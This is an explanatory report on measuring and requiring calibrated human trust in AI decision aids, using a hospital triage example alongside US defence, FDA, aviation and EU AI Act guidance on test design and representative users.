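# Calibrating trust in AI decision aids: representative users and trust measures in testing

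## What it means for trust to match a decision aid's reliability

An AI decision aid gives advice that a person may accept or reject, such as hospital software that marks a likely tumour on a scan or a program that scores loan applicants for a bank officer. No aid is right every time, so a good result depends partly on the person who receives the advice. A user who accepts all of it will act on the aid's mistakes, and one who ignores all of it gains nothing from the aid. Researchers use the term "calibrated trust" for trust that avoids both problems by rising and falling with how often the aid is right.

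Concern about matching trust to a decision aid's reliability dates to the 1980s, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). Computer-based aids were spreading then, and early studies found people following advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how users could calibrate their trust in such aids, and interest grew sharply after 2012.

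Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 studies from 2012 to mid-2022 and found several competing definitions of "appropriate trust". Some researchers meant that users' beliefs about a system's performance match its actual performance. Others meant the share of tasks in which users followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, which amounts to the accuracy of their final decisions. A user can do well by one definition and badly by the other.

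### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that they can depend on the aid when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer who uses an AI credit score, knowing that the score could be wrong and that a wrong score may lead to a default. If the officer already knew the answer, or lost nothing by a bad score, trust would not be involved.

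An aid's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, above all its reliability, which is how often its advice is right under stated conditions. Reliance is whether the user accepts the advice and acts on it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how trust relates to reliance. It borrows a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. For anyone testing an aid, the distinction between belief and attitude matters less than the gap between what users think and what they do. Workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of using the system all affect whether users who trust an aid rely on it.

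People can rely on a decision aid without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A nurse on an understaffed night shift may have little trust in the hospital's triage software but follow it because forty patients are waiting and she cannot assess them all properly. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for military testers, describes the same pattern in operators who fall back on a system because they receive more explanation than they can process. A radiologist may think her scan-reading aid is excellent but still read every scan herself before accepting its advice, because her department requires two independent readings.

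Experiments also show that users' trust in a system can differ from their use of its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A person may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

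### The triage example

Suppose a hospital gives its emergency nurses an aid that advises "admit" or "discharge" for each patient. The aid is right in 90% of adult cases and 60% of child cases. A nurse working without the aid is right in 67.5% of cases in both groups. Adults and children arrive in equal numbers, and the nurse cannot tell which individual pieces of advice are wrong. Age is then an operating condition, meaning a feature of the case or setting that the aid's reliability may vary with.

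| What the nurse does | Adults right | Children right | All patients right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Follows it for adults only | 90% | 67.5% | 78.75% |
| Follows it for children only | 67.5% | 60% | 63.75% |

A nurse who always follows the aid makes 300 right decisions for 400 patients. Following it only for adults raises that to 315, because the nurse judges children better than the aid does.

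### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a system. It is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

Calibration alone does not give the nurse the best result in the table. If she believes that the aid is right 75% of the time, she is correct about the aid as a whole. She also has good reason to always follow it, since she is right only 67.5% of the time on her own, but she then does worse with children than she would have without it. Her trust lacks specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the system. Lee and See divide this into functional specificity, where trust differs between functions or modes, and temporal specificity, where trust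 follows changes from one moment to the next. If the laboratory feed failed for an hour and the aid kept giving advice without blood results, a nurse with high temporal specificity would trust it less for that hour.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a second nurse believes that the aid is right for 78% of adults and 72% of children. She has noticed a difference, but she thinks it is 6 points when it is actually 30. Both of her figures are above 67.5%, so she follows the aid for every patient and gets 75% right, just like her colleague. A third nurse puts the figures at 80% and 65%. She is off by ten points on adults and five on children, but she still makes the best choice for both groups because only her figure for adults is above 67.5%.

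So users need to judge correctly whether the aid is more reliable than they are, even if their trust doesn't match its reliability exactly. This requires them to judge their own ability well too, which they often fail to do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in their own performance than in an automated system's, although the system copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

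Jacovi and Miller make a similar point with an imagined model that does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task, but whose errors cluster in some kinds of case. Once users know which kinds, they can sensibly trust the model in the rest. On this view, trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall accuracy than on access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

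It is less clear how specific people's trust tends to be. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. But Razin and Alexander describe "contagion", in which one function's failure lowers trust in unrelated functions, as a well-known bias. The two accounts may be compatible, since Lee and See add that how specific trust is depends on what the operators see and what they are trying to do.

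Trust also takes time to adjust. In the work that Lee and See review, a fault had its largest effect immediately, and the effect then faded. An equation of this form accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Reliance also affects trust. People who do not use a system see less of what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow. As a result, two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can end up at opposite extremes.

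### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or decide badly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could help. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

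Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For disuse, they describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

Disuse can be reasonable. According to Parasuraman and Riley, it is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the event is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour in every thousand, and a detector catches 95% of faults but also sounds in 5% of fault-free hours. Over 100,000 hours it gives 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real. An operator who stops responding has correctly learned that most alarms are false, but will now also miss the 95 faults that the detector catches.

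Misuse of the Patriot air-defence system seems to have been a problem of specificity. In the 2003 Iraq war, the system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. In both cases, Razin and Alexander write, the operators had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles, but they had been trained to trust the system. Testing before the war had covered hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, while the war itself involved tens of thousands of friendly flights. Many other factors contributed, as Razin and Alexander say, but success against missiles was weak evidence that the system could recognise a friendly aircraft.

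Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is plainly wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to treat a system's advice as inferior and avoid using it. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with users' belief in their own ability, as a source of underuse. One person can show both tendencies. Lee and See cite work in which people who expected perfect performance abandoned the automation after finding it imperfect. In related work by the same group, people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated one. Test planners therefore have to look for both too much trust and too little, as Strausberger's *T&E of Autonomous Systems* (2017) urged the military test community to do.

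### Trust that has the right cause

Jacovi and Miller use a stricter definition, under which trust is warranted only if the aid's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a polished interface and an accurate model tend to go together because a well-funded project may produce both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. Testers can check whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after making the model actually better or worse, since warranted trust will change with the model.

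Mehrotra and colleagues call trust appropriate when its level matches the aid's actual trustworthiness, even if that trust isn't based on good evidence.

The definition a tester adopts may not matter much if the aid never changes. But suppose a nurse trusts the triage aid on adults at about the right level because it looks professional. She follows it for adults only and is right in 78.75% of cases. Then a software update cuts its reliability with adults to 60% without changing the screens. Her trust stays the same, so she keeps following the aid and is now right in 63.75% of cases, worse than the 67.5% she would manage alone. A nurse who based her trust on how her adult patients fared would have a chance to notice the drop. A tester who holds the aid's reliability fixed cannot tell these two nurses apart.

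### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to trust calibration as a general-purpose goal. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker accepted a correct recommendation, but we can infer little from that about whether the decision was good.

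Benk and Sokol argue that following advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to lift, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Calibration also assumes that the aid can be scored against a known right answer and that the user's goals stay fixed while they decide. Both assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the possible states and consequences are known. In large-world problems, some states and consequences can't be known, and the user's goals may change along the way, sometimes because of the AI. Benk and Sokol think that researchers have carried calibration over from small-world problems to medicine, policing and investment without checking that it still applies.

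The hiking case is weaker than it looks, because the aid was reliable about distance and the hiker relied on it for safety. Lee and See call that mistake low functional specificity, and Jacovi and Miller insist that any talk of trust must state what the user is trusting the system to do. The point about right answers is harder to rebut. "Right in 90% of adult cases" assumes that someone has settled which adults should have been admitted. Later events show that a patient with a missed heart attack should have been. But when a frail patient wants to go home, two good doctors may disagree, and nothing that happens afterwards will show which of them was right. If many cases are like that, the 90% partly measures agreement with whoever decided the right answers.

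Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-specified problems and do not call trust irrelevant. They also concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it. They consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal basis in statistical decision theory, but answer that such a basis again assumes a small world, where the values and the best choice are known. That answer seems right, but it only limits the method to small-world problems and does not undermine its use there.

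Testers could also drop trust by measuring only reliance, and the evidence that trust ratings are a poor guide to behaviour is a reason to do so. But reliance in a test reflects the staffing, rules and time pressure of that test. If Lee and See are right that trust guides reliance within such constraints, trust is one of the few clues to what users will do once the constraints change. Razin and Alexander want testers to measure both, and they warn against simply maximising trust, which vendors have an interest in doing.

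On balance, calibrated trust is worth keeping as a goal when someone can define, before the test, what will count as right advice and for which cases. Without that definition, the aid has no reliability figure for trust to match, and a high trust score is evidence of little except that users like the aid.

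## Turning "users should trust it" into a testable requirement

Testers can only use a requirement if some result would fail it, and no result would fail "users shall trust the system." The requirement doesn't specify which users, what they should trust the system to do, in which cases, or how much. A hospital testing a triage aid could fill these gaps with a questionnaire and a pass mark, such as an average rating of 4 out of 5, but nurses might well give the aid a 4 overall while it gives them wrong advice on 40% of children.

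A pass mark for trust also rewards developers for persuading users. Making the aid more reliable with children may take years of new data, while a cleaner screen and a good demonstration can raise trust ratings in weeks. An honest developer may even score worse, because a notice that the aid does poorly with children would probably lower nurses' ratings while improving their decisions.

Official language can make building trust sound like a goal in itself. CDAO (2024), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, described its frameworks for testing AI as "aimed at building trust". *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies report for the US Air Force, presents trust and "justified confidence" as ways of gaining users' buy-in. The word "justified" shows that neither body wants trust regardless of merit. But a contractor who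 has promised only to build trust can keep that promise without improving the aid.

### What official texts require

The US Department of Defense has dealt with this problem in more detail than most official bodies. CDAO's framework for testing how people work with AI dates from April 2024. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the rules for operational tests, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still building the system. A companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act on their own. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of civilian systems.

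| Text | Force and scope | Task concerning trust |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO human-systems framework, April 2024 | Recommendation to military testers | Measure users' trust across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance |
| Department of Defense manual, December 2024 | Binding on operational tests in the department; excludes generative AI | Evaluate whether "confidence" exists between user and system |
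| Department of Defense AI guidebook, February 2025 | Guidance | Design the system, and the plan for using it, so that users' trust is calibrated |
| Department of Defense autonomy guidebook, September 2025 | Guidance; excludes decision aids that do not physically act | Distinguish a person's trust from the system's trustworthiness |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law for high-risk systems; excludes purely military ones | Enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much |

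CDAO's wording comes closest to something a tester could use, because it ties trust to performance under each condition. According to the Department of Defense's February guidebook, which summarises the framework, users have properly calibrated trust when their reliance matches the system's performance. Each programme decides how close the match has to be.

The binding manual is weaker on this point, because even a crew with far too much confidence would satisfy its wording, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Two neighbouring items partly make up for this by requiring testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A crew that trusted blindly should do badly on the second. But the version of the manual that took effect on December 9, 2024 does not apply to generative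 AI or reinforcement learning, which the Department of Defense intends to add once test procedures mature. Until then, the manual does not cover aids built on large language models, and it is the only one of the four Pentagon texts that binds testers.

The September guidebook does not cover purely advisory aids like the triage software, so it is useful here mainly for its vocabulary. In it, the Department of Defense treats trust as personal, varying with experience, training and personality, and trustworthiness as a property that testers can measure more objectively. The department largely leaves managing the personal differences to military leaders.

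Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most legal weight outside the military. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so it would cover the hospital's aid in Europe. Awareness is a modest aim, because a nurse who knows about automation bias may still accept wrong advice. The article also does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting right advice.

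Providers also have to check which date now applies to their product. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as triage and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

None of the five texts sets a numerical limit on overreliance or underreliance, so each project has to work out its own.

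### Naming the decision, the users and the conditions

For the triage aid, the decision is whether to admit or discharge a patient, and the users are the hospital's emergency nurses at normal staffing levels. The hospital must also define correct advice. It might ask three senior doctors to review each record 30 days later, without seeing the aid's advice, and set aside the cases on which they disagree.

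"Nurses" could still mean the average nurse or every nurse. If the average overreliance rate is 40%, one nurse may be accepting 90% of the wrong advice she gets. In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense makes a similar complaint about requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which could mean the best human or the average one, at their peak or on a typical day. It adds that people differ widely in how they respond to AI, and that a programme can deal with this by training users or restricting who can use the system. A hospital that plans to train its nurses should therefore run the test with nurses who have had that training and no more.

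The next step is to list the operating conditions, where it is easy to write too much or too little. The Department of Defense's September guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who try to specify every movement end up with contradictions, such as an arm that must not touch objects but must grasp the tool. If they instead remove everything they cannot specify, the designer has almost nothing to work from.

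A condition seems worth listing for a decision aid if the aid's reliability probably differs with it and the user can see it. Age meets both criteria, as does a failed laboratory feed if the screen shows the failure. A difference between two makes of blood analyser might change the aid's reliability just as much, but nurses can't adjust their reliance to it if they can't tell which machine produced a result, so the developer has to fix that problem or display it.

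Testers then measure the aid's reliability in each condition, because an overall figure can hide differences between conditions. The triage aid's 75%, for example, combines 90% for adults and 60% for children. Under the manual, the Department of Defense requires an independent test set that shares no cases with the training data and that the developer never sees. The test set should resemble real operations but also include unfamiliar cases.

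A set that mirrors the usual mix of patients may contain too few of the cases that matter most. The Department of Defense notes in its February guidebook that many military systems must work in very rare events, for which a statistically representative sample is insufficient and may be counterproductive. If newborns make up one patient in 500, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two. The hospital would have to collect more newborn cases, or tell nurses that nobody knows how reliable the aid is with newborns.

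### Weighing the two errors

The February guidebook also uses an imagined chemical-weapons detector to illustrate the danger of a requirement that covers only one kind of error. If the contract rewards a high chance of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms will rise, possibly until the detector is useless on real missions. Covering both kinds of error is still not enough, because the developer may weigh them differently from the commanders who bear the consequences. The Department of Defense concludes that developers cannot generally set acceptable error limits by themselves.

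The same thing can happen with reliance. A limit on overreliance alone encourages users to reject everything, and a limit on underreliance alone encourages them to accept everything. For a given set of cases, the total cost is:

cost = (wrong advice accepted × cost of accepting it) + (right advice rejected × cost of rejecting it)

In a hypothetical example, a triage aid advises nurses on 400 patients, half of them children. Its advice is right for 300 patients and wrong for 100, of whom 80 are children. Advice counts as accepted whenever the nurse's final decision matches it. A nurse judging alone is right 67.5% of the time, both when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

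| What the nurses do | Wrong advice accepted (of 100) | Right advice rejected (of 300) | Wrong decisions | Cost if accepting wrong advice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the aid | 32.5 | 97.5 | 130 | 162.5 |
| Always follow it | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Follow it for adults only | 46 | 39 | 85 | 131 |
| Accept 40% of wrong advice, reject 15% of right advice | 40 | 45 | 85 | 125 |

Always following the aid is better than ignoring it if both errors are equally bad, but worse if accepting wrong advice is twice as bad as rejecting correct advice. The hospital therefore can't say which habit is worse until it has decided how bad each error is.

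Those values depend on what happens to the patients. With only two options, a sick patient goes home whether the nurse accepts a wrong "discharge" or rejects a right "admit". Counting accepted wrong advice double makes sense only in certain cases, for instance when the aid's wrong advice is mostly to discharge sick patients, while nurses who reject its right advice mostly admit people who could have gone home. Otherwise, the hospital should set separate limits for "admit" and "discharge" advice.

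### Setting the limits and the proof

The last row of the table gives a reasonable pair of limits. Nurses who accept at most 40% of wrong advice and reject at most 15% of right advice will make at most 85 wrong decisions in 400, which equals the best simple rule, following the aid for adults only. Other pairs, such as 25% and 20%, also give 85. The choice between them depends on the costs and on what nurses can manage in a pilot test. The requirement might then read:

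> Emergency nurses using the aid at normal staffing levels, with equal numbers of adult and child patients, shall accept at most 40% of its wrong advice and reject at most 15% of its right advice. For each rate, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval shall be at or below the limit. Nurses shall accept a smaller share of the aid's advice for children than for adults.

The requirement uses a confidence interval because a test covers only a sample of decisions. Suppose nurses in a test accept 30 of 100 pieces of wrong advice. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% interval from about 22% to 39.6%, which is below the 40% limit, so the aid passes. With 31 acceptances, the upper end is 40.6% and the aid fails. If the true rate were exactly 40%, the aid would pass about once in 40 tests. It would pass about half the time if the hospital required only an observed rate of 40%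 or less.

So the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the aid approved, and a small test makes that burden heavier. Six acceptances in 20 is also 30%, but the interval then reaches 52%. (These figures treat every decision as independent. When each nurse decides many cases the true interval is usually wider, which affects how large the test must be.)

The clause about children proves little by itself, although it seems the most direct test of calibration because it checks whether reliance falls where reliability falls. Nurses who ignored the aid completely would still agree with it in 64% of adult cases and 53.5% of child cases, because their own judgement is usually right and the aid is right more often with adults. They would also meet the 40% limit, with an overreliance rate of 32.5%, and would fail only the limit on rejecting right advice. A gap in agreement between adults and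 children is therefore evidence of how nurses use the aid only when it is clearly larger than those 10.5 points.

The overall limit can also hide a problem with one group. Only 20 of the 100 pieces of wrong advice concern adults, so nurses could accept all 20 and still stay within the 40% limit by accepting no more than 20 of the 80 that concern children. This may not be a fault. Accepting all the advice about adults gives 90% right decisions, while applying the 40% and 15% limits to adults separately would allow as few as 82.5%. If nurses cannot spot the aid's rare mistakes with adults, it is better for them to follow its advice about adults.

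### When the limit becomes a target

The Department of Defense quotes Goodhart's law in its September guidebook: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The department warns that clear numerical thresholds encourage people to aim for them or design around them.

A developer could meet the triage limits in several unhelpful ways. The easiest is to fill the test with absurd mistakes that any nurse would catch. To prevent this, testers can use the aid's own mistakes on cases the developer has never seen, which is a good reason to copy the manual's rule on independent data. The developer could also supply its own staff as test users, or the hospital could supply its best nurses. CDAO's framework recommends assessing training on representative users rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The developer could also make nurses click through a warning before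 accepting any advice. That would reduce overreliance, but nurses would probably reject more correct advice too, which testers should be able to detect with the 15% limit. Neither limit measures the time nurses would lose to the warnings.

An aid can also improve and then fail a fixed limit on overreliance. Suppose nurses reject 60 of the aid's 100 mistakes and accept 40. The developer then corrects 50 of the mistakes that nurses were catching and 10 of those they were missing. The aid now makes 40 mistakes, of which nurses accept 30. Fewer patients suffer from bad advice, but the overreliance rate has risen from 40% to 75% because the remaining mistakes are mostly the ones that are hard to notice. The better aid would therefore fail a limit, such as 50%, that the worse one met. Testers should report the number of wrong decisions alongside the two rates, and the hospital should recalculate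 its limits when the aid's reliability changes.

The Department of Defense draws a stronger conclusion, that policy should specify outcomes, decisions and processes and avoid particular metrics. It cites its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems but sets no technical threshold. The directive dates from 2012 and needed only small changes in its 2023 update. This is good advice for a policy meant to last a decade. But a requirement for one version of one aid in one hospital can include a number, because the people who wrote it can revise it. Without a number, they would still be arguing about whether nurses trust the aid enough.

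### Aids that are much more accurate than their users

The 40% limit assumes that nurses do some good by rejecting advice. That assumption becomes doubtful when the aid is far more accurate than its user. For example, a hypothetical diagnostic system might be right in 83% of very hard cases, while doctors working without it are right in only 36%.

If doctors received this system's advice on 100 of the hard cases and exactly met the triage limits, they would reject about 10 of its 17 wrong diagnoses and 12 of its 83 right ones. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one, because there are many possible diagnoses. If the doctors then found the right one 36% of the time, they would gain about 4 correct diagnoses and lose 12, ending with about 74 instead of the 83 they would get by accepting all the advice. Even if they caught all the system's mistakes, they would gain only about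 6, so rejecting more than about 7% of its right diagnoses would leave them with fewer correct diagnoses overall.

The 36% is probably too high, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too. But doctors who could read the system's reasoning might do better than doctors working alone. The two accuracy figures can't settle this, because they don't measure how often doctors would reject the system's advice or how well they would choose which advice to reject.

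A requirement for such an aid should start from how well the aid performs alone. If doctors using the aid do worse than that, stricter limits on overreliance will probably widen the gap, and the hospital has to ask what it wants the doctor's review to accomplish. Requiring a person to make the decision does not guarantee that they will use their own judgement. In the Department of Defense's example, a missile defence operator with seconds to respond may blindly trust the system or refuse to trust it at all.

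There can still be good reasons for review. Patients may want a person to answer for the decision, and some mistakes are so serious that catching a few justifies many unnecessary checks. The consequences of rejecting advice also matter. If a doctor doubts the aid's advice that a patient has not had a heart attack, they can order a blood test before deciding, which does far less harm than replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one. A hospital can reasonably set a strict limit on overreliance for that advice, while asking doctors to reject very little of the aid's right advice elsewhere.

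## Choosing representative users and involving them from the start

The triage requirement applies to "emergency nurses at normal staffing levels", but a hospital could test only people who fit that description and still learn little about its own staff. US law on military testing similarly leaves open what makes a user typical. *Should you Rely on That AI?* quotes the legal definition of an operational test, which involves use by "typical military users". The report covers a 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS).

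### Defining the user groups

The 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, treats two groups of users as distinct if they would do different tasks with the device or if their characteristics would probably change how they interact with it. Because people differ in many ways, the FDA tells manufacturers to concentrate on differences that could affect the use of the particular device.

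For a decision aid, the differences between users that matter are those that affect when they accept advice or when they should. Skill affects both, so nurses with different levels of skill should differ in how they use a triage aid that is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children.

| Nurse | Adults right, alone | Children right, alone | Best use of the aid | All patients right with that use |
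|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly qualified | 60% | 55% | Follow it for everyone | 75% |
| Average | 67.5% | 67.5% | Follow it for adults only | 78.75% |
| Very experienced | 92% | 80% | Ignore it | 86% |

Very experienced nurses do better using their own judgment for every patient, but newly qualified nurses do better following the aid when the patient is a child. The hospital therefore needs to test the aid with both groups, in roughly the proportions it employs them.

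Experience also changes the kinds of mistakes people make. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends that cockpit tests include some pilots near the minimum flight hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours. It also recommends including both captains and first officers, but advises against selecting by age alone, because age mostly tracks experience. Research on reliance offers little help in choosing a mix of experience levels, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

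Workload depends on the shift as much as on the person. The same nurse may check the aid's advice carefully at ten in the morning and accept it without checking at three in the morning. Even if she is a representative user, testing her in a quiet room on her day off won't show how she uses the aid at work. The FDA wants simulated tests to include whatever could affect use of the device, such as dim light, several alarms at once and competing tasks. It also normally expects participants to live in the United States, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language differ between countries.

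Test participants can easily misrepresent users' attitudes to AI, because enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 30% of a hospital's nurses are enthusiastic about AI, and 60% of the enthusiasts volunteer for the test but only 20% of the other nurses do. Enthusiasts then make up 56% of the volunteers. If enthusiasts accept 55% of wrong advice and the others accept 30%, the rate is 37.5% for all the nurses but 44% for the volunteers. The aid would exceed the 40% limit in the test, although it meets the limit for the nurses as a whole. Volunteers could also accept less wrong advice than the nurses as a whole, if enthusiasts know more about how such aids fail. Drawing names from the staff rota and paying people for their time avoids much of the problem. Testers should also ask about attitudes before anyone sees the aid, because afterwards the answers will partly reflect how the session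 went.

A hospital can't treat every combination of characteristics as a separate group. Three roles, two levels of experience, two shifts and two attitudes to AI already make 24 groups. GAMA bases the choice of groups on the purpose of the test. For example, pilots' language matters in a test of label wording but not in a test of whether they can reach a switch. For the triage aid, skill probably justifies separate groups because the best way to use the aid depends on it. The hospital can include a mix of shifts and attitudes in each group.

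### Engineers, contractors and golden crews

CDAO advises against testing with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews for several reasons. An engineer who helped build the triage aid knows from its results that it does badly with feverish children, so she will catch mistakes that a nurse would miss. A contractor's employee may know less about the model but has an interest in the test's outcome. The FDA lets companies use their own employees in early trials, but warns that these employees may know the device too well or hesitate to give an honest opinion. It excludes them from the final test unless all the real users are employees, as with some specialised service staff.

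GAMA applies a similar rule to test pilots. Its advice grew out of reviews that followed the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. One of those reviews recommended testing with trained pilots who resemble the eventual users. For certification tests, GAMA ranks airline and other operational pilots first and the manufacturer's development test pilots last. It says that test pilots who worked on the design or helped prepare the scenarios should not take part.

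GAMA, which represents manufacturers, accepts a company test pilot who used to fly for an airline as a substitute for an airline pilot if the authorities agree. This is understandable when airline crews are expensive and hard to schedule, but the test pilot has since been trained to find faults. A nurse who now works for the aid's developer would be a poor substitute for the same reason.

Testing with golden crews, who are hand-picked for their ability, can be badly misleading, as the very experienced nurses in the table show. Average nurses who ignored the aid would exceed the 15% limit on rejecting right advice. But if very experienced nurses ignored it, and were equally accurate whether its advice was right or wrong, they would reject only about 13% of its right advice and accept about 18% of its wrong advice. In a large enough test they would meet the whole triage requirement, and the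 hospital would approve the aid even though they had ignored its advice.

Newly qualified nurses, by contrast, would do best to follow the aid every time, but they would then accept all its wrong advice and fail the 40% limit. The hospital calculated that limit for average nurses, so it has to recalculate it for a group with very different skill.

### How many people to recruit

The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group for a final usability test. GAMA recommends three to five flight crews. Both numbers are meant for finding faults in a design. If a fault trips up a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* test users runs into it is:

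chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 15 users, a test has a 79% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in ten and a 99.5% chance of revealing one that affects three in ten. A test with five crews has only a 41% chance of revealing a fault that affects one crew in ten.

The formula assumes that every user is equally likely to meet the fault, which the FDA points out is not true of real users. The FDA relies instead on an experiment in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003), which tested 60 people and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the known problems, but others found only 55%. According to the FDA's summary, every set of 15 found at least 90%, and the average was 97%. All 60 people used the same software, so 15 is a rule of thumb, and the FDA says that some devices need more. A separate FDA guidance document (2026) covers the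 human factors information manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device.

These numbers are too small for testing a reliance requirement, because the hospital wants to know how often nurses accept wrong advice. If one nurse enters a child's weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms, the test has exposed a fault that designers can fix. But the requirement allows nurses to accept 40% of wrong advice, so a single nurse accepting a wrong "discharge" recommendation is almost no evidence of whether the software meets it. The FDA says its final usability test is not meant to measure how often an error occurs or to check the result against a numerical limit.

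Suppose 15 nurses each receive one piece of wrong advice and six accept it. The observed overreliance rate is 40%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 20% to 64%. Giving each nurse more cases narrows the interval only up to a point, because nurses differ. Suppose each nurse decides enough cases to reveal her own rate exactly, and these rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 15 nurses, the 95% interval for the average still extends about 11 points either way, so the observed average must be 29% or lower to show that the true average is below 40%. With 60 nurses, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, and an observed average just under 35% is enough. A test with 15 nurses can show a team which screens to fix, but a hospital that wants to know its nurses' overreliance rate usually needs several times as many.

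### What users can change before the final test

By the final test, the team has usually gathered its data, trained the model and finalized the interface, so fixing a fault may mean repeating months of work. The Department of Defense calls early testing of calibrated trust critical for avoiding costly rework, and the FDA notes that a final test that uncovers serious design faults becomes another development trial. Participants in ARLIS's workshop complained that AI developers often treat the user as an afterthought. They wanted project teams to study operators' work, knowledge and skills at the start of procurement and turn the findings into requirements.

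Observation can begin before a model exists. Observers can use what the FDA calls contextual inquiry, which means watching people use an existing device, similar to the planned one, in its normal setting and asking them what they are doing and why. Observers of triage might find that blood results usually arrive after the nurse has decided, so a model that depends on them would give its advice too late. They might also find that nurses have little trouble deciding whom to admit but want help deciding whom to see first.

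At this point the hospital can still change the aid's purpose or drop it. MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a list of questions for development teams from a US non-profit research organisation, describes a forecasting system that performed well when it had enough data. Real operations could never supply enough, but nobody seems to have asked about this in time, and the programme was cancelled. A late test could have revealed the same problem, but only after the developers had built the system.

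Observers should also record how often nurses are right without the aid. The hospital needs that figure to decide who should follow the aid and for which patients. It is harder to get later, because months of working with an aid may change how nurses judge patients on their own.

The team then divides the work between the nurse and the aid, which can reduce how often the nurse has to decide whether to trust it. If the triage aid gives no advice about children, an average nurse who follows all its advice will be right in 78.75% of cases. This is her best result in the table, and she can get it without knowing how reliable the aid is. The FDA prefers design changes like this to warnings and training, because people may not have the manual at hand and may forget what they learned.

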